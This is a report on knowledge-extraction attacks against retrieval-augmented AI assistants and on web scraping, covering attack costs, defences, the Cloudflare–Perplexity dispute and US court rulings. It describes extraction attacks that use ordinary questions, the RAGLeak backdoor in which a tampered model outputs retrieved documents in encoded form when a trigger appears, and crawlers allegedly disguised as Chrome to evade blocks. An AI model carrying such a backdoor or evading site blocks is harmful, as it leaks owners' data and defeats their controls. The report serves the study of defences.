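An attacker can also collect facts by asking the kind of questions a customer would ask. *Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does this automatically. The software maps the things mentioned so far and how they are related, and uses the gaps in the map to choose its next question. The researchers tested it on stores of 1,000 documents, with ten retrieved for each question. The table gives results for an assistant based on a small Llama model. Costs are calculated at $20 per 1,000 searches, the rate the paper cites for a commercial service.

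| Documents | Share retrieved in 1,000 queries | Queries to reach 70% | Cost of reaching 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid research | 49% | 4,040 | $81 |
| Scientific papers | 66% | 1,163 | $23 |
| Consumer health | 80% | 595 | $12 |
| Patients' questions and answers | 81% | 568 | $11 |

If each answer had used ten new documents, 70 queries would have been enough to reach 70%. The software needed 8 to 58 times as many, mostly because the system kept retrieving documents it had already used.

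In these figures, a document counts as soon as the system retrieves it, even if the answer reveals only one sentence from it. Yao and colleagues therefore also built replacement assistants from the collected answers. The replacements answered only 38% to 53% of test questions and declined the rest. That might be enough for a crude imitation, but a paying customer would notice the unanswered questions.

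Estimates of how much ordinary questions can extract differ widely. Wang and colleagues reported that their method reached 58% to 87% of the possible maximum in 256 queries on undefended systems. When Zhang and colleagues tested the same method on GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, it scored 7% to 30%. The scores differ partly because Zhang and colleagues looked for answers that reproduced much of a passage's wording, which the method deliberately avoids. But the method also retrieved fewer new passages in their tests, between 15% and 68% of the maximum, so the difference in scoring doesn't explain the whole gap.

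Wang and colleagues built a replacement from one filtered assistant, and it answered 43% of multiple-choice questions correctly. In a separate test on the same collection, which covers the Pokémon games, the original assistant scored 92% with similar filters. Ordinary questions can extract useful knowledge, but neither group came close to copying a whole service.

### Filters and detectors for document stores

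Filters stop most demands to repeat documents but do little against ordinary questions. The next table shows what share of the possible maximum each kind of attack obtained from the Pokémon collection in Wang and colleagues' tests. The last column shows how well the assistant still served honest users.

| Defence | Best attack that demands the text | Ordinary questions | Honest users' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
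| None | 29% | 61% | 94% |
| Filters on requests | 0% | 56% | 92% |
| Blocking answers that repeat documents | 14% | 58% | not reported |
| Replacing a tenth of retrieved documents with unrelated ones | not reported | 13% | 0% |

Mixing in unrelated documents was the only one of these defences that greatly reduced how much people could extract by asking ordinary questions, but it also made the assistant useless to everyone. The assistant's accuracy on multiple-choice questions was zero, which is worse than guessing, so it had probably stopped giving usable answers.

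Another possible defence is to ignore documents that don't match the question closely enough. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, scored how well each document matched the question, with 1 as a perfect match. A minimum score of 0.3 hindered attacks that used unnatural text but had less effect on ordinary questions, which typically scored about 0.4. A minimum of 0.5 or higher nearly stopped all the attacks but also made the system miss many documents that honest users needed.

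Some defences that rewrite requests can help the attacker. When Yao and colleagues had the assistant rewrite each question before searching, the average share of documents their software retrieved rose from 69% to 74%, because the search found more relevant material with clearer questions.

Wang and colleagues also tried to detect attackers with two detectors, one based on sequences of queries and the other on their meaning. Both caught nearly all of the older attacks. But when tuned to flag 1% of honest traffic, they caught only 3% and 0%, respectively, of the attacks that used ordinary questions. At 10%, they caught only 24% and 11%.

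*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead detects copied text. Its system adds random strings to the retrieved passages and stops any answer that contains one. An attacker might tell the model to leave out anything that looks like such a string, so the system also runs a hidden request that asks the model to output the string, and treats failure as a sign of interference. The method does not cover attackers who only ask ordinary questions, because the answers they receive don't need to copy the passages.

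Paraphrasing may lose or change important details. *RAGLeak* (2026) describes how an attacker could avoid this by tampering with the language model before a company installs it. The model behaves normally until a query contains a secret trigger, then outputs the retrieved documents in an encoded form. A filter that compares the answer with the original text could miss the copying, so companies also need to know where their models come from.

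A provider can also plant invented facts in its store and later check whether a competitor's assistant repeats them. *SentinelRAG* (2026) calculates how many planted facts are needed, allowing for the chance that the competitor's system won't retrieve or repeat one. In its example, testing a complete copy would produce 50 matches on average, and the provider needs at least five to make an accusation. The provider would reach that threshold 99.9% of the time if the competitor had copied 30% of the store, but only about 56% of the time if it had copied 10%.

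Rate limits become more useful as the store grows. At 1,000 queries a day, one account could retrieve 70% of any of the small test stores within five days. If the number of queries grew in proportion to the store's size, retrieving 70% of the full Covid collection of 171,300 documents would take about 692,000 queries and cost nearly $14,000. At the same daily limit, one account would need almost two years, but 100 accounts would need a week.

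A provider could instead limit how many different documents each account draws on, much as B4B and ADAGE penalise accounts whose queries range widely. Few users of a support assistant would notice the limit, because most need only the documents about their own equipment. However, an attacker with 20 accounts could still collect 1,000 documents by taking 50 through each.

### Crawler rules, paywalls and paid crawling

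A public website usually has no user accounts to which it can apply limits. Its owner can use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that automated visitors, or crawlers, should avoid. Compliance is voluntary, and the technical standard for these files, published in 2022, states that the rules are not a form of access authorisation.

Some site operators also ask crawlers to wait between requests or enforce a limit on requests from each network address. At one page every ten seconds, a crawler can read 8,640 pages a day and would take 116 days to read a site with a million pages. Spreading the work over 100 addresses would cut that to just over one day.

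How well a paywall protects articles depends on whether the reader's browser or the site's server enforces it. Some sites send the whole article and use code in the browser to hide it, so software that ignores the code can read the text. Others store the count of free articles in the browser, where the reader can erase it. A site that sends the text only to logged-in subscribers avoids both weaknesses, but a subscriber can still copy articles one at a time. Many publishers also let search engines read the full text, which gives operators of other crawlers a reason to disguise them as search engines. A site can detect this by checking whether the visitor's IP address belongs to the search engine it names.

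Bot firewalls check for signs that a visitor is a program, such as an unusual browser configuration or a suspicious network address, and may then block the visitor or require it to pass a test. Honest crawlers can identify themselves with cryptographic signatures, which are much harder to forge than a name. However, these signatures don't help detect a crawler that poses as a person.

In July 2025 Cloudflare, which runs security and delivery services for millions of websites, began blocking known AI crawlers by default on new sites. It also started a trial of paid crawling, in which a crawler that requests a page receives a price and gets the page if its operator agrees to pay. At a hypothetical tenth of a cent per page, a million pages would cost $1,000. An AI company might pay that to avoid a legal dispute, but an operator whose crawler can pass as a human reader for less has little financial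 reason to.

### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, of disguising some of its crawlers. Cloudflare had registered new domains that no search engine had listed, and used robots.txt to forbid all crawling. When Cloudflare staff asked Perplexity about these sites, it gave them detailed information about the sites' contents.

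Cloudflare said that when sites blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, requests came from software posing as an ordinary Chrome browser, using IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range. It estimated this hidden traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared crawler. In a similar test, ChatGPT stopped crawling when robots.txt disallowed it. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the hidden traffic.

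Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with that of BrowserBase, an outside company that runs browsers in the cloud. It said it used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also argued that fetching a page to answer a user's question is different from crawling the web to build a collection, and that an assistant acting for a person should have the same access as that person.

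Perplexity's reply casts doubt on Cloudflare's estimate of request volume, which outsiders can't check. It is less convincing against the test with new domains, because that result didn't depend on counting requests. Perplexity's argument about users raises a fair question about what robots.txt should cover, but doesn't explain why software would need to pose as Chrome. Cloudflare also had a commercial interest in the accusation, because it sells protection against bots.

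### Scraping in US courts

US courts have given website owners only limited control over public pages. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, a federal appeals court held in April 2022 that collecting data from pages anyone can view probably doesn't violate the main US anti-hacking law. But later that year the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's terms, and hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment and an order to stop.

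Contracts are less useful against scrapers that never log in. In January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms didn't forbid the data company Bright Data from collecting public pages while logged out. In May 2024 another judge in the same court dismissed X's complaint against Bright Data, partly because X was using its terms to control the copying of users' posts, which is a matter for copyright law.

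Website owners have continued to sue over scraping. In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, claiming that Anthropic had taken users' posts for training in breach of Reddit's terms. Anthropic disputed the claims. In October 2025 Reddit sued Perplexity, the data company SerpApi and others under a law against bypassing technical protections for copyrighted works. It alleged that they had evaded Google's defences to collect Reddit posts from search results. Google sued SerpApi under the same law in December.

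The anti-circumvention rule in the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers only protections that effectively control access. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had broken this rule by ignoring robots.txt, because robots.txt is only a request and doesn't block crawlers. A site owner relying on the rule therefore has a stronger case with a login or a working bot firewall than with robots.txt alone, even if a determined scraper can get past both.
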